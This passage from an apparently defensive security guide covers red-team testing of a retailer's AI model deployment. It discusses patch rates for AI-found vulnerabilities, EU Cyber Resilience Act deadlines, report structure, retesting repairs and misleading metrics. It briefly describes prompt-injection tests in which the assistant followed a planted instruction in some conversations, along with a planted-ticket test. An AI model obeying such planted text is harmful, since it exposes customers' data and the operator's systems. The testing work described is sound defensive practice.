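Anthropic had not answered Poireault's questions when the article appeared, but its dashboard shows a higher patch rate than the ledger does. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 findings that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied. This is 12% of the 5,087 it had reported, compared with about 4% going by the ledger's "fixed" mark. Anthropic also says that patches take a long time and that the shortage of people to check findings is "the rate limiting step".

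Timing partly explains the low share. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 2,096 findings as reported to maintainers, so Anthropic marked more than half of the 4,866 as reported in its ledger over the next two months. It updates the ledger in batches, though, and may have sent some of those reports earlier.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two sets of numbers and finds that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, chose the less favorable one. But *Glasswing* agrees that too much of the work falls on maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, some because the projects had asked for everything. Of 34 reports that curl published, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six low and had yet to decide on nine.

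The AI's severity ratings also need checking. Of 27 early findings with CVEs, the model rated eight critical, while outside scorers and the maintainers rated only one critical, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. If the retailer's testers use an AI agent, a person should reproduce each flaw and rate its severity again before sending it to a maintainer.

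### What European law requires

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report through a central platform when attackers exploit a flaw in their product or a severe incident affects its security. The Act covers software and connected devices on the EU market, including those that went on sale before the rules began.

| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
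|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also inform affected users. A flaw that authorized testers exploit doesn't trigger the deadlines, because the Act counts a flaw as exploited only if a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. But if the testers find traces of a real intruder, the deadlines may already be running for the company whose product the intruder exploited.

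An assistant that customers use only on the retailer's website probably falls outside the Act. If the retailer also offers the assistant in a shopping app in the EU, the app is probably a product under the Act, and the servers that the app needs for its functions count as part of it. The retailer's lawyers should decide whether the Act applies before the exercise, because 24 hours is too short for the discussion. If a real intruder has read European customers' orders, data-protection law separately requires a report to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

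When the Act's other main duties take effect on December 11, 2027, manufacturers that find a flaw in a component they use will have to tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Volunteers who publish code outside any commercial activity have no such duties, so a private report will still be the only way for the retailer to get much of its software fixed.

### A report that a reader can judge

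The reader needs to know what the team tested as well as what it found. The first table in the report should therefore cover every component in the inventory, including those that the team skipped. Three rows from the retailer's might read:

| Component and version | Dates | Result | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, exact version and image digest | November 16–17 | Tested; two failures | Staging only |
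| Video code in the inference server | November 10 | Present but unreachable | True only for a text-only model |
| Helpdesk vendor's service | – | Not tested | The vendor didn't give permission |

"Not tested" and "unreachable" should be separate labels, because the team has evidence that an attacker can't reach the video code but knows nothing about the helpdesk service.

Tests that gave no result also need their own list, because a failed model scan doesn't show that the model is clean. Suppose the team ran 60 tests, of which 38 passed, 14 failed and 8 gave no result because a scan timed out or a canary didn't work. Counting those eight as passes gives a pass rate of 77%, and leaving them out gives 73%, but the retailer passed only 63% of the 60 tests. The report should give all three counts and explain each missing result.

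Each finding needs enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For the order lookup, the entry might be:

- **What happened:** a visitor without a login read an invented customer's order.
- **Where and when:** order server, exact version, staging, November 18, 14:20 UTC.
- **Evidence:** the request, the returned order number, and the server's log entry.
- **How often:** 10 of 10 direct calls; 9 of 10 through the chat window.
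- **Root cause:** the server checks the framework's key but not the user's login.
- **Owner and deadline:** the head of the orders team; lookup off today, permanent fix in two weeks.
- **Proof of repair:** the same calls fail for visitors, and customers can still see their own orders.

Root causes usually get too little attention. The retailer's 14 failures may come from only a few decisions. If missing network rules caused five of them, accounts with overly broad permissions four, and automatic installation of new versions three, three repairs would deal with 12 failures. Tracking the failures in 14 separate tickets could hide these shared causes, which would then lead to new failures next year.

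Every finding needs one named owner, because if it belongs to "the platform team", the person working on it can go on holiday and nobody notices that the work has stopped. If a manager accepts a weakness, the report records the reason, the manager's name and the date the decision expires. The full report would also help an attacker, so the retailer should restrict who can read it and give other managers a summary without addresses or account names.

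### Testing the repairs

An owner may mark a ticket "closed" after changing a file that nobody has deployed yet. A tester who didn't make the repair should first confirm that the new version is running, then repeat the original test from the same starting point. Next, the tester should try a related route, such as checking whether visitors who can no longer look up one order can still search all orders. Finally, the tester should check that a logged-in customer can still look up their own order, because a server that refuses everybody would pass the previous two tests.

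A permission check should give the same result every time, so a few calls for each kind of user are enough. A repair that depends on the model's behavior needs many more. Suppose the assistant followed a planted instruction in 6 of 50 conversations before the repair and in none of 50 afterward. If the true rate were still 12%, the chance of 50 clean conversations would be

0.88^50 ≈ 0.2%,

so the repair almost certainly helped. But a remaining rate of up to about 6% would still fit the result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 conversations without a failure.

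A passed retest can also become out of date. The retailer should repeat the relevant tests after any of these changes:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, adapter or chat template | Model loading and origin, planted text, and every "unreachable" label that depends on the model |
| New inference-server version or option | Open ports, routes without a key, isolation between users |
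| New tool, or a changed description or permission | The permission table and the planted ticket |
| New cluster version, GPU driver or container setting | Routes out of the container |
| New build step, or an exception to the approval rules | Package installation and self-approval |
| New entry in CISA's catalog for a component in use | Whether an attacker can reach that flaw |
| New owner or address for a supplier | Origin checks, permissions and outgoing connections |

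The list works only if the test doesn't depend on someone remembering to run it. A build job can compare the new inventory with the old one and open a ticket when a listed item changes.

### Numbers that mislead

Managers often want a single measure of whether security is improving, but the number of findings is a poor one. If next year's team reports 25 findings instead of 14, the deployment may be less secure, or the team may have been more skilled or had more time. A target for fewer findings also rewards hiring weaker testers.

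The scanner pass rate can rise for equally bad reasons. The retailer could raise it by removing components from the inventory or by ignoring the errors when the scanner can't read a file's format.

Average severity can depend on a single project with many advisories. In *npm's AI Severity Number Doesn't Mean What It Looks Like*, Costa examined JavaScript package advisories from the first half of 2026. One agent gateway accounted for 550 of the 710 advisories for AI packages. Without it, 65.0% of the AI advisories were high or critical, compared with 54.7% for non-AI packages. Including it lowered the AI share to 44.5%, which made AI packages look safer than the rest.

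The average repair time leaves out findings that haven't been repaired. If the retailer fixes ten findings in 12 days on average and leaves four open for 90 days, the average is still 12 days. The retailer would do better to report how many of the 14 findings passed a retest by their deadline, and how many routes to the stolen keys and the altered answers still work.
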